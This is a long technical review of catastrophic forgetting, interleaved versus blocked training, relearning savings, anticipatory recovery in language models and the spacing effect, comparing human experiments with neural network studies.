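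The researchers trained networks on interleaved tasks with values of *α* from 0 to 0.95. As *α* rose, accuracy fell, mainly on images for which the two tasks required different answers. The networks' two boundaries merged into a single diagonal one, and fewer hidden units specialised in one task. Their errors resembled those of the people who had practised both gardens together.

A lagging signal explains the disadvantage of interleaving but doesn't prevent forgetting in blocked training. To prevent it, the researchers used gating. They first set the weights from the task units by hand, so that half of the hidden units received an input of +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, and the other half received the reverse. Units that the signal switches off have a gradient of zero, so training on the second task can't change the weights leading into them. An adaptive resonance network protects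 inactive categories in much the same way. With this gating, the network no longer forgot the first task.

They then looked for a way in which the network could learn the gates itself. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. They used a version called Oja's rule, which also keeps the weights from growing without limit. For an input unit with activity *x*, a hidden unit with activity *y* and a weight *w* between them,

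Δ*w* = *η* *y* (*x* − *yw*),

where *η* is the learning rate. If the inputs average zero, the rule turns a hidden unit's weights towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the spot images, that direction is the difference between the two task units, since one is on whenever the other is off. Each hidden unit therefore ends up with opposite weights from the two task units, which is what a gate needs. When the researchers alternated a Hebbian step with an ordinary gradient step on every trial, accuracy on the first task stayed at its maximum throughout training on the second.

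The method needs a careful balance between the two learning rates. The network forgot more as the blocks got longer, although with blocks twice as long it still did better than a network without the Hebbian step. When the inputs were pictures of the actual trees, the task signal was no longer the largest source of variation, so the researchers had to apply the Hebbian rule only to the weights from the task units. This means the researchers identified the task signal themselves instead of leaving that to the network. They also tested only two tasks, and they cite earlier work in which gating alone didn't prevent forgetting when there were many tasks.

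Their final network combined the lagging signal with Hebbian gating and trained on 200 trials per task, as the human participants had. It did better after blocked training than after interleaved training, whereas an ordinary network did the reverse. About 41% of the final network's hidden units specialised in one task after blocked training, compared with under 1% after interleaved training. The two mechanisms together are enough to produce the human pattern, but this is weaker evidence that people use them, since the researchers added the lag to reproduce the worse performance after interleaved training.

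Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control*, arrived at a similar model using a different task. Their network learned to identify which of two people ranked higher in popularity or competence, with a cue indicating which quality to compare. The 16 people were arranged in a four-by-four grid of ranks that was not shown to the network. The network was trained on pairs one rank apart and tested on pairs further apart.

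A control module named after the prefrontal cortex multiplied half of the hidden units by a control strength *γ* and the other half by zero, depending on the cue. The researchers set these gates by hand. A maintenance setting *λ* determined how much of the previous trial's control signal carried over.

| Network | Blocked training | Interleaved training |
|---|---|---|
| No control module | Forgets the first quality | 100% |
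| Module, *γ* = 1, *λ* = 0 | Little forgetting | 100% |
| Module, *γ* = 1, *λ* = 0.9 | Little forgetting | Clearly worse |
| Module, *γ* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.9 | Little forgetting | Good again |

They interpret the last two rows as a trade-off in which strong control prevents interference but makes switching harder. A narrower explanation is the arithmetic of their formula. On every trial, the module subtracts 1 − *λ*, which is 0.1 here, from the previous signal and carries over the rest. A signal of strength 1 therefore takes ten trials to fade after a switch, while a signal of strength 0.1 disappears at once. A model in which the signal shrank by a fixed proportion would not show this sudden recovery.

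### Similar and dissimilar categories

In the garden experiment, the correct answer for many trees depended on the garden. In most category learning, each object has only one label, and interleaving often helps people learn. According to Carvalho and Goldstone, whether it helps depends on how similar the categories are.

They showed students curvy blobs, which they introduced as alien cells. All members of a category shared one curved segment that defined it. In the high-similarity set, blobs also shared most of their other features, both within and between categories. In the low-similarity set, members of the same category shared only the defining segment, and members of different categories shared no features.

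In the first experiment, 44 students learned the high-similarity set and 32 learned the low-similarity set. Each student learned three categories in the blocked order and three others in the interleaved order, with 288 practice trials in each order. On each trial, a blob appeared for half a second, the student guessed its category, and the blob reappeared with the right answer. The test used the 24 blobs from training and 24 new ones. Students classified new blobs better after interleaving in the high-similarity set and after blocking in the low-similarity set. The researchers excluded 15 students who had not performed above chance during training, all from the high-similarity group, so the result for similar categories comes from the more successful two thirds of that group.

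They propose that learners compare each object with the one before it. Learners notice differences when the two belong to different categories, which helps them tell alligators from crocodiles, and common features when the two belong to the same category, which helps when its members look very different from each other, as animals do. In a further experiment, the previous object stayed on the screen next to the new one. Interleaving still helped with similar categories, but the order no longer mattered for dissimilar ones. In a third experiment, blocking was again better for dissimilar categories.

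That advantage is the less certain half of the result. In *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning* (Carvalho and Goldstone, 2014), 113 students learned the same kinds of blobs and took tests immediately and 24 hours later. The benefit of interleaving again depended on similarity, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.04). Interleaving helped with similar categories, and neither order was clearly better for dissimilar ones. During practice, students did better with the blocked order for both kinds of category, so practice performance was a poor guide to test performance.

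The delay was meant to reveal any benefit from wider spacing, which tends to grow with the retention interval in studies of memory for repeated items. The delay didn't increase the advantage of interleaving. Students had a short refresher before the second test, but 63 others who had only the refresher scored close to chance, so the refresher can't explain the results by itself.

Other experiments lengthen the gaps between items without changing their order. Carvalho and Goldstone describe one by Kang and Pashler in which people learned to recognise painters' styles. Some people saw the paintings blocked by painter, with an unrelated task after each painting to space them out, but only interleaving the painters beat ordinary blocking. In a study by Birnbaum and colleagues, extra delays made blocked practice more effective but interleaved practice less effective, apparently because they made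 it harder to compare neighbouring items. Gaps therefore seem to have some effect of their own, but placing different categories next to each other explains more of the benefit of interleaving.

The learner's approach matters too. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* (2025) reports two experiments in which some participants were told to look for a rule and others to memorise the examples.

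| Instruction | Better order | Advantage, experiment 1 | Advantage, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a rule | Blocked | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Memorise | Interleaved | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The advantages are measured in standard deviations. The first experiment mostly replicated an earlier study, and the second found that the pattern lasted over a delay and through retraining. The direction of the advantages was consistent, but their sizes varied a lot, even though the two experiments used the same method up to the first test. Much of that variation is probably due to chance.

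### Learning in context and learning in the weights

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, offer one explanation for both patterns. They start from a 2016 study by Noh and colleagues, in which people learned to sort items into two categories. When a single feature determined the category, people did 0.47 standard deviations better with blocked training. When the category depended on both features together, which makes the rule hard to put into words, they did 0.33 standard deviations better with interleaved training.

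Russin and colleagues attribute these results to two ways in which a network can learn. In-weight learning is ordinary training, in which errors change the weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the network uses examples in its input to answer a new question. For instance, given "strawberry → red, banana → yellow, plum →", a language model can continue with "purple".

The first network started from random weights and was trained to sort items with two features, each with eight possible values. It trained on 32 of the 64 possible items. It could learn only through its weights, and it did better with interleaved examples whether or not the categories followed a simple rule. In the blocked order, its accuracy on category A collapsed while it trained on category B.

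They then trained a second network on 12,000 different sorting tasks, a procedure called meta-learning. Each task had a simple rule and presented its examples in blocks. With its weights frozen, this network could solve new tasks from the examples in its input. It did better on tasks with a rule than on tasks without one, and better when the examples came in blocks.

Finally, they unfroze the weights and let the network learn new tasks in both blocked and interleaved order. On tasks with a simple rule, the network was almost always right from the start if the examples came in blocks, so there was little error to learn from, the weights barely changed, and nothing was overwritten. On tasks without a simple rule, in-context learning failed, the errors were large, and the weights changed a lot. Blocking caused forgetting on these tasks, and interleaving worked better. A single network thus reproduced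 both human results.

A second set of experiments used a task in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined one coordinate and species the other. People studied 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. In the original study, 47 of 58 people (81%) worked them out after blocked practice, and 36 of 60 (60%) after interleaved practice. The meta-trained network also did better after blocked practice. The network without meta-learning could learn the nine combinations by updating its weights but failed on the rest in every condition.

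The choice of meta-training tasks weakens this evidence, because all of them presented their examples in blocks. Russin and colleagues confirm that the training data determine when the advantage for blocks appears. The experiment shows that experience can produce such an advantage, but not that it did so in people.

Tests on two language models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, partly address this objection because neither had been trained for the task. Both placed new coloured animals on the grid well after seeing nine examples in the prompt, and they did better when the examples were blocked than when they were interleaved. Both did poorly when the grid was rotated so that neither feature determined a coordinate on its own. Russin and colleagues suspect that the advantage of blocking comes from training on ordinary writing, in which related examples tend to follow one another. They add that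 human brains probably also have built-in features that favour blocking.

In-context learning reduces retention. The researchers randomly blocked the network's access to examples in its input, which they compare to overloading a person's working memory. The network then generalised less well at first and made more errors, so its weights changed more. When they later tested it without examples in the input, it retained more than a network that had had full access. They cite experiments in which people under a heavier memory load also learned more slowly but retained more.

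In blocked training, a network that learns a block in context doesn't overwrite earlier knowledge, but it also stores little of the new material in its weights. It therefore loses much of what it learned once the examples are no longer in the input.

### Whether people and networks differ in kind

Many papers, including those of Flesch and his co-authors, contrast people, who can learn tasks one after another, with standard networks, which overwrite earlier tasks. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) dispute this contrast in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*.

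In one study, 305 people learned where imaginary plants grow on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. Within a task, every plant's winter location lay at the same angle from its summer location, for example 120° clockwise. Participants learned six plants with one angle (task A), then six new plants (task B), and then went back to the first six. Each task had 120 training trials, and nobody announced the change. For one group the angle stayed the same in task B, for a second it shifted by 30°, and for a third it shifted by 180°. For each participant, a neural network trained on the same sequence of trials.

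Both people and networks did better at the start of task B when its angle was closer to the old one. When they returned to task A, the networks with a 30° shift used the new angle for the old plants, while those with a 180° shift went back to the correct one. People showed the same tendency more weakly. Those with a 30° shift were more likely to use the wrong angle than those with a 180° shift, by about half a standard deviation, in both the original sample and a replication.

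The networks' hidden layers explain the pattern. When the angle was the same or had shifted by 30°, a network represented both sets of plants in the same two dimensions of its hidden layer, so learning task B also changed how it handled task A. After a 180° shift, it formed a second pair of dimensions at right angles to the first. Similarly, the student network of Lee and colleagues reused a specialised hidden unit for a related task and used an idle one for an unrelated task. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025), a study of brain activity and networks, also found interference when tasks were similar but not identical.

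The averages hide a difference among the people with a 30° shift. Of the 80 who had learned the new angle, 38 also applied it to the old plants, and Holton and colleagues call them "lumpers". The other 42, the "splitters", went back to the old angle for those plants.

| | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy on starting task B | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on a plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 |
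| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Recall of which plants came first | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants. Changing the size of a network's initial weights could make it behave like either group. With small initial weights, the hidden layer adapts to the structure of the task, and the networks always used the new angle on the old plants. With large initial weights, the hidden layer keeps a fairly distinct pattern for each plant, and the probability of using the new angle was 0.20. Elastic weight consolidation and replay, the usual remedies for forgetting, did not reproduce the splitters' behaviour. The researchers caution that initial weight size has no direct counterpart in the brain and that the two types may not carry over to other tasks.

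Their case against a difference in kind is persuasive for interference between similar tasks, but the experiment can't settle the dispute about order. Everyone learned the tasks in blocks, so it did not test whether mixing them would have hurt people and helped networks. The interference was also mild by the standards of catastrophic forgetting. Using an angle that is 30° off lowers accuracy by a sixth of the scale, whereas the network in the spot experiment fell to chance. The two tasks also used different plants, so they never required conflicting answers for the same plant, whereas the two gardens required them for many of the trees.

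The better candidate for a real difference is therefore that people do worse with interleaved training, at least compared with networks that learn only by changing their weights. Even this difference isn't fundamental, since networks can show the same disadvantage when given a lagging task signal or the ability to learn in context. Researchers could test the question more directly by adding a group to the map task that practised both angles in mixed order before returning to the first set of plants.

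## Relearning after a gap and recovery before a return

Nearly all the experiments so far measured how well a network answered when tested. But a network that gives wrong answers about a category may relearn it in far fewer steps than it first needed, which means that some of the earlier learning survived in the weights. Networks sometimes even begin to recover old material while still training on something else.

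### Measuring what a wrong answer hides

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus practised lists of 12 to 36 random syllables until he could recite them. Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, recount that he forgot each list from one day to the next, but needed less practice every day to master it again. Psychologists call this reduction savings. For a network, one can define relearning savings as

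1 − (steps to regain a criterion) / (steps to reach it the first time).

Suppose the criterion is 90% accuracy on a category, and the network trains on other categories between its presentations:

| Presentation | Accuracy beforehand | Steps to reach 90% | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 1,000 | None |
| Second | 10% | 400 | 60% |
| Third | 10% | 250 | 75% |
| Fourth | 10% | 160 | 84% |

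Judged by accuracy, this invented network loses everything in every gap. Judged by savings, it keeps a little more each time.

Savings alone don't prove that the category itself survived. Earlier training may have taught the network to process images in general, in which case it would learn a brand-new category just as quickly. Hetherington and Seidenberg dealt with this in 1989 by comparing relearning with the learning of an equally hard new set of sums. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used tighter controls. Zhou invented 576 facts and gave a language model with 1.5 billion parameters one of three histories for each:

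| History | What the model trained on |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code, and another entity whose element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

All the models then trained on the same stream of other new facts, without replay. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained them on each of 192 test facts separately. A fact new to the model took just under four steps to reach a probability of 90% among its eight possible answers. Models that had learned the fact before needed about 0.7 fewer steps than models with the control history, a saving of 18% of the steps needed to teach it from scratch. The wrong history gave no advantage, so practice at answering the question probably doesn't explain the savings, although the competing answer may have slowed relearning.

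The effect is small. The forgetting was only partial, so the learned facts started retraining slightly ahead of the control facts. Zhou could remove this lead only by damaging the model so badly that it answered both sets at chance. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for the lead, and they stayed about the same size from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, while the amount of forgetting visible in the answers rose and fell.

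### Ten tasks, one added at a time

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, followed savings over many rounds of retraining. Their images showed four or five objects of different colours, shapes and textures. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contained a red object, and the ten tasks in a run all concerned the same property. An ordinary network, with nothing to protect it from forgetting, learned them in ten episodes:

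1. The first episode trained the network on one task.
2. Each later episode added a task. Half of the images went to the new task, and the earlier tasks shared the other half equally.
3. An episode ended when the network answered 95% of unseen images correctly on every task so far.

Across 180 runs, accuracy on the first task dropped below 95% when a new task came in, but the drop shrank in every episode and had essentially vanished by the last few. The number of examples the network needed to bring an old task back to 95% fell too. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the decline was roughly a straight line, which is the mark of a power law:

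examples needed ≈ *a* × *n*^(−*b*),

where *n* is the number of times the network has trained on the task. If *b* were 1, the second round would take half as many examples as the first, and the tenth would take a tenth. Each round removes a smaller share of the remaining effort than the one before, so most of the benefit comes early.

To measure forgetting directly, Davidson and Mozer copied the network at the start of each episode and trained the copy on the new task alone. They described the decline in accuracy on an old task as

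accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × *α* *e*^(−*βt*),

where 0.5 is the score from guessing and *t* counts batches of 1,500 examples. The forgetting rate *β* fell with each extra round of training. With *α* = 1, a drop in *β* from 0.1 to 0.02 would raise accuracy after ten batches from 68% to 91%. The exponential shape is less certain than the trend, because a power law fitted the first half of the curves better and the exponential predicted the second half only slightly better.

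The network took longer to learn the second task than the first, and it needed more examples to relearn the first task in the second episode than it had needed to learn it originally. From the third task on, it learned each new task faster than the last. Much of the early difficulty came from similarity between tasks. When successive tasks concerned different properties, such as colour and then shape, the interference between the first two nearly disappeared. It also disappeared when the first convolutional layer received a signal identifying the task. Davidson and Mozer conclude that most of the later improvement comes from learning to process images in general. If so, an experiment with only two similar tasks, a common design in research on forgetting, makes forgetting look unusually severe.

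None of this tests the effect of gap length, because the old tasks left the training stream only in the copies. Tasks that the network had practised more often also had more related tasks beside them, and both differences seem to matter. Among tasks with equal practice, those introduced later took less retraining. By the tenth episode, each old task received only 2,500 images per pass through the data, compared with 22,500 in the second, so training on the other tasks probably helped the network regain it.

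### Two tasks that alternate

Mayo and colleagues removed tasks from the stream completely. They split the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five categories each and switched between them after a fixed number of passes. One pass took 48 steps, so each task was absent for 144 steps at a time when training switched every three passes and for 720 steps when it switched every fifteen. Total training was the same in every schedule. Each task had its own output layer, so any forgetting had to come from changes to the shared layers.

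Longer absences caused more forgetting. The network relearned much faster than it had first learned. Early in training, accuracy did not recover quickly after a switch, but later it rose sharply within a few steps. Even a well-practised network still lost accuracy at every switch and needed several updates to return to its best.

When Mayo and colleagues asked other researchers whether a network that alternates between two tasks could ever master both, opinion was about evenly split. Their network did master both, using runs of fifteen passes and more than twice the training that either task would need alone. Its accuracy on unseen images also kept improving. A network that trained on the tasks in two long blocks forgot the first. They suggest that both tasks push some weights in the same direction, only one task pushes others, and the two tasks push the rest in opposite directions. Over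 many alternations, the first two groups grow, while the third doesn't settle on values that help either task. In their account, this separates the tasks without any mechanism designed to do so.

Repetition doesn't always make memories more durable. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that repeatedly learned to cross a simple grid world until they succeeded 80% of the time, then trained in an empty grid until their success at crossing fell to 10% or less. In six runs, forgetting took longer as the cycles went on, but in others, forgetting and relearning repeated at a regular pace.

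### Recovery before a document returns

In all these experiments, recovery began when the old material came back. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found language models that began to recover before then. They trained a pretrained model with a billion parameters on 100 news articles in a fixed order. The model trained on the first 256 tokens of each article for ten steps before moving to the next, and it went through the whole list five times. Each input contained text from only one article.

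On the first trip through the list, the model's loss on article 1 rose as it trained on the others, as one would expect. On the second trip, the loss rose until about article 60 and then fell. By the time article 1 came round again, the model had undone more than half of its forgetting. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery and score it as

(peak loss − loss just before the return) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous training).

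If the loss on an article is 0.5 right after training, rises to 2.5, and has fallen to 1.3 just before the article returns, the score is (2.5 − 1.3) / (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The effect vanished when the researchers reshuffled the articles on every trip, and the loss then kept rising until the return. It also depended strongly on size. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, showed hardly any recovery, while the score jumped at 410 million and was higher in larger models. Models that started from random weights recovered too, though less, and needed at least eight transformer blocks and internal representations of at least 512 numbers per token. Other conditions mattered as well:

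- Recovery appeared with lists of 10 to 200 articles.
- It was weaker with longer extracts, fewer steps per article or more frozen layers. With a single step per article, a slight effect appeared only at a higher learning rate.
- Hiding up to 30% of the tokens at random, or shifting the extract from one trip to the next, weakened it but didn't remove it.
- Some image models showed it as well, less strongly than the language models.

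The common factor seems to be how well the model fits each article before leaving it.

The name suggests that the model predicts what is coming, but the evidence favours a simpler account. Training on an article lowered the loss on the previous one in the list nearly as much as on the next one, so the model seems to treat neighbours in the list as similar, whichever comes first. Yang and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model. Each task *i* has an input *x*ᵢ, which a slowly changing matrix *P* turns into a point *Px*ᵢ. A second set of weights, *w*, adapts quickly. In the simplest version, the loss on task *i* is half the squared distance between *Px*ᵢ and *w*, and training on the task has two steps:

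1. *P* changes a little, which moves the task's point a short way towards *w*.
2. *w* jumps to the task's point, so the loss on that task becomes zero.

When a task arrives, *w* is at the previous task's point, so each task's point moves towards its predecessor's. This pulls neighbours together much faster than it shrinks the list as a whole. With 25 tasks whose inputs don't overlap and a step that covers a tenth of the distance, a pattern in which neighbouring tasks sit on opposite sides shrinks by about 18% per cycle. A pattern that varies smoothly once around the list shrinks by only about 0.4%. After enough cycles, nearly all that remains is the smooth pattern, and the points form a ring in the order of the list. As training goes round the ring, *w* moves away from task 1's point and then back towards it, so the loss on task 1 rises and then falls.

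The real model's weights behaved similarly. When reduced to three dimensions, the last layer's weights traced a helix that made one full turn per cycle and gradually converged. The toy model doesn't explain why the effect is strongest in language models. Its recovery also keeps growing for many cycles, whereas recovery in language models peaks after two or three.

A fixed order helps a learner that is scored on whatever comes next. In the billion-parameter model, the average loss on each article just before training on it was 1.03 in the fixed order and 1.51 with reshuffling. In the linear model, a fixed cycle can cause more forgetting than a random order, but this doesn't contradict the result, because forgetting there is measured over every earlier task, not only the one about to return.

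*Fresh in memory* (2025) later found that the order of training leaves a trace inside a language model even without a cycle. The researchers trained models on six sets of data in turn. A simple linear classifier could then tell from a model's internal activity whether material came from the first set or the last, with about 85% accuracy in one model with eight billion parameters. Similar classifiers stayed at chance when the researchers mixed the six sets from the start. A ring would encode this kind of information, but the experiment didn't repeat the sequence, so it doesn't show whether the trace helps recovery.

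### Recovery with no return at all

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied a transformer that recovered old facts without training on them again. The model first learned invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. For each question, such as which city a person comes from, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. The model then trained on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

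Recall of the A facts collapsed well before the model had learned the new ones, partly returned as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

Suppose the model's logits for someone from Boston are 6 for Boston, 4 for Denver and 3 for Lisbon, and only Lisbon is in B's half. Early errors on the new people push the model towards that half. Because the questions are worded similarly, their internal representations share a component, so the push affects all of them. If it adds 5 to every answer in B's half, Lisbon's logit rises to 8 and the model gets the question wrong. Boston's logit is still higher than Denver's, so what the model learned about this person is intact. In an image classifier, a general shift in the final layer towards the current categories can hide an old category in much the same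 way.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each representation to a fixed length, so the part specific to each person shrinks as the common shift grows. This does no harm until the model has learned the new people individually. The shift then gets in the way, and training reverses it for both old and new facts. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the final decline. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the logits of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

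They found the same collapse in OLMo 2, a pretrained language model with a billion parameters. The old facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, but when the new facts concerned the makers of real products, the old ones kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. A product's type hints at its maker, so the shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of these old facts, so the training had mostly hidden them rather than erased them. Further training on new material can therefore bring back old knowledge, but not reliably.

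### Does a drop in accuracy overstate the loss?

Mayo and colleagues argue that forgetting may be a less fundamental problem than the field assumes if a network consolidates what it practises repeatedly and relearns the rest quickly. A good deal of other evidence supports them. Accuracy on absent categories rises in long streams where categories return many times, and training a new final layer recovers much of what image classifiers seem to lose. Accuracy is also a crude measure, since a small shift in the scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one while leaving nearly everything else unchanged.

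*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) takes the idea to its limit by describing a trained network as a list of memories left by its training examples. The memories of an old task then stay in the model indefinitely and only become "silent" when a new task follows. This sense of survival is too broad to be much use, because an ordinary network stores only the sum of its updates. If a later update cancels an earlier one, nobody can recover either from the weights alone.

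One reason to take the accuracy drop at face value is how people use these systems. A robot that has not seen a chair for a long time must recognise the next one at first sight, even if twenty labelled photographs would be enough to restore the category. Those photographs may not be available, and training on them would lower its accuracy on other categories. Methods that reveal hidden knowledge often have the same weakness, because fitting a new final layer requires old data that an incremental learner no longer has.

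Some of the loss is also real. The slow decline that Palit and colleagues found came from changes to individual facts, and removing the common shift didn't repair them. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that deep forgetting, which a new final layer can't repair, reached similar levels in domain-incremental and class-incremental streams, even though every category stays in use throughout a domain-incremental stream.

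If a model must classify a category correctly as soon as it returns, the right measure is accuracy before any retraining. If a few early mistakes are tolerable and labelled examples will arrive, the number of steps to recovery matters more. That number could also guide replay, since a category that has fallen to 10% accuracy but recovers in four steps needs less rehearsal than one that has fallen to 40% and takes four hundred.

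The difference matters most when someone wants a model to forget, for instance to remove private data or a dangerous capability. A low score overstates what the model has lost, which makes the model look safer than it is. To show that a model has really lost a fact, one would have to retrain it and find that it learns the fact no faster than a comparable model that never had it. Fast relearning can also help safety. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports that when later training had weakened a language model's safe behaviour, renewed safety training restored it substantially faster than the original training had instilled it.

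## The spacing effect in human memory and in neural networks

Ebbinghaus, who measured how much faster he relearned old lists of syllables, was the first to notice that people remember material better when they spread out their practice. Hundreds of experiments have since confirmed this spacing effect. A controlled test gives every learner the same number of presentations and the same retention interval, and varies only the gap between presentations.

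Suppose two groups study a list twice and take a test 30 days after the second session. One group studies twice in a row, and the other waits a week between sessions. If the second group remembers more, the gap is the likely cause. If the test instead came 30 days after the *first* session, the second group would have studied a week more recently, which alone could explain a better score. Some claims of a spacing effect in artificial systems have this flaw.

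### The best gap between two study sessions

Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, combined 839 measurements from 317 experiments. They asked separately whether any gap between study sessions beats none and whether a longer gap beats a shorter one. Only about a dozen of the studies they reviewed tested people after a day or more, so the review offers little basis for advice on remembering something for a year.

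In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) ran an online experiment with 1,354 people. Each person studied 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway), until they had answered every question correctly once. In a second session up to 105 days later, they took two tests on each fact and saw the answers. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the second session. The second session was the same length for everyone. By contrast, an earlier study of foreign vocabulary had trained people to a fixed standard in every session, so those with wider gaps, who had forgotten more, also got more practice.

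For every retention interval, scores rose as the gap grew and then fell. The best gaps below come from smooth curves through the data. The last column compares the best gap tested with a gap of about three minutes.

| Retention interval | Best gap for recall | Best gap as a share of the interval | Best gap for multiple choice | Relative gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 1.6 days | 10% |
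| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 7 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 10 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 25 days | 77% |

The best gap grew with the retention interval, but more slowly. The exact values are uncertain because some combinations of gap and interval were tested with fewer than 30 people.

Cepeda and colleagues summarised the recall data with a formula. For a gap of *g* days and a retention interval of *t* days,

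recall = *A* × (0.011*t* + 1)^(−*R*),

where *A* = 0.76 + 0.24*e*^(−0.017*g*) is recall right after the second session, and *R* = 1 + 0.092 × (ln(*g* + 1) − 3.453)² sets the speed of forgetting. It gives these values:

| Gap | Recall after 7 days | Recall after 350 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 4% |
| 3 days | 89% | 11% |
| 21 days | 86% | 19% |
| 105 days | 74% | 13% |

When the gap between two study sessions is wider, people recall slightly less immediately after the second session but forget more slowly afterwards, up to a gap of about 31 days. The benefit of slower forgetting accumulates, so wider gaps work better for later tests. When the test is far away, a gap that is too long also does less harm than one that is too short. *Optimizing Distributed Practice* reports the same pattern in two further studies, where recall rises sharply and then declines gradually as the gap widens.

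### Children learning categories

These experiments measure memory for facts people have already studied. A classifier must also recognise new examples, and one might expect gaps to make this harder, since a learner who has forgotten the first example can't compare it with the second.

Vlach, Sandhofer and Kornell (2008), in *The spacing effect in children's memory and category induction*, tested the spacing effect with 36 three-year-olds. The children saw a new toy with an invented name, such as "wug", three times for ten seconds each, either back to back or 30 seconds apart with unrelated play in between. Half of the children saw the same object each time, and the others saw three wugs of the same shape but different colours and textures. Three minutes after the last presentation, each child had to pick out the wug from four objects. For the children who had seen three different wugs, the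 correct object was one they had never seen.

Spacing helped both groups, so it improved generalisation as well as retention. The retention interval was the same throughout. Alternating between categories explains much of the advantage of interleaving in adults, but it did not produce the benefit here, because no other category appeared during the gaps. The benefits for retention and generalisation did not differ reliably, but with 18 children in each group the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

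*Equal spacing and expanding schedules in children's categorization and generalization* (Vlach, Sandhofer and Bjork, 2014) compared two spacing schedules in 48 three-year-olds, who saw four examples of each category. The gaps between examples were 30, 30 and 30 seconds for some children and 10, 30 and 50 seconds for others. The two groups did about equally well on an immediate test with new examples, but children with the lengthening gaps did better on a test the next day (p = 0.015). Both schedules had the same total gap time and the same retention intervals. However, each condition had only 12 children, and the researchers note that equal gaps have sometimes worked better for adults.

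### The argument that forgetting helps

A popular explanation treats forgetting as the cause of the benefit:

1. During a gap, the memory of the first presentation fades.
2. Retrieving a faded memory takes more effort.
3. A successful but effortful retrieval strengthens the memory more and slows later forgetting.

According to the effort argument, retrieval has to succeed to help, so very long gaps do worse because the learner can no longer retrieve anything and has to start again. Similarly, in an early model that *The right time to learn (2016)* describes, closely spaced trials saturate the memory, widely spaced ones fail to reinforce it, and the best interval lies in between. Vlach and colleagues use the effort argument to explain their lengthening gaps. A short first gap makes the first retrieval likely to succeed, and longer ones keep later retrievals difficult as the memory gets stronger.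 For categories, spacing may also help because children forget surface details such as colour during a gap, which makes the shared shape stand out.

Other theories explain the same results without appealing to effort. People may pay less attention to something they have just seen, or the memory may need time to consolidate. Alternatively, the learner's surroundings and state of mind may change during the gap, linking the memory to more cues that can later bring it back. Inattention fits the children's results poorly, because varied toys should have held their attention better than identical ones, yet spacing helped in both cases. Cepeda and colleagues point out that theories based on short-term memory cannot explain effects that unfold over weeks.

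Simply adding up memory traces doesn't work either. Suppose each presentation leaves a trace that fades as a power of its age, and the strength of a memory is the sum

*t*₁^(−0.5) + *t*₂^(−0.5),

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the ages of the traces in days. If both presentations came ten days before the test, the strength is 0.63. If the first came twenty days before, it is 0.54, so spacing makes the memory weaker. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture (2026)* describes two repairs. In one, by Pavlik and Anderson, a trace fades faster if the memory was still strong when the trace formed. In the other, each presentation only tops the memory up to a fixed level, so a presentation that comes too soon adds little. The first repair has its own trouble with the long-term data. When Cepeda and colleagues simulated the Pavlik and Anderson model, they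 could not reproduce both the growth of the best gap and its shrinking share of the retention interval.

### Whether the premises hold for gradient descent

The first premise holds for a neural network, which forgets a category while it is absent. The second holds only loosely, because a network doesn't search its memory, and a training step takes the same amount of computation whatever the network has forgotten. The closest thing to effort is the error, since the gradient on a returning category's logit grows as the probability of the right answer falls.

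The third premise does not follow from this, because a larger update does not necessarily leave a stronger memory. Suppose each presentation raises the log-odds of the right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that answer. If *p* is still 95%, another presentation raises it to 95.2%. If *p* has fallen to 10%, the update is 18 times as large, but it raises *p* only to 21%.

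Suppose a single number describes the strength of a memory, and both learning and forgetting keep stronger memories ahead of weaker ones. Two learners have equally strong memories after the first presentation. One gets the second presentation immediately and the other gets it after a gap, during which its memory weakens. The spaced learner's memory is still weaker after the second presentation, and it stays weaker until the test if the retention intervals are equal. A learner of this kind cannot show a spacing effect unless its updates are so large that they overshoot.

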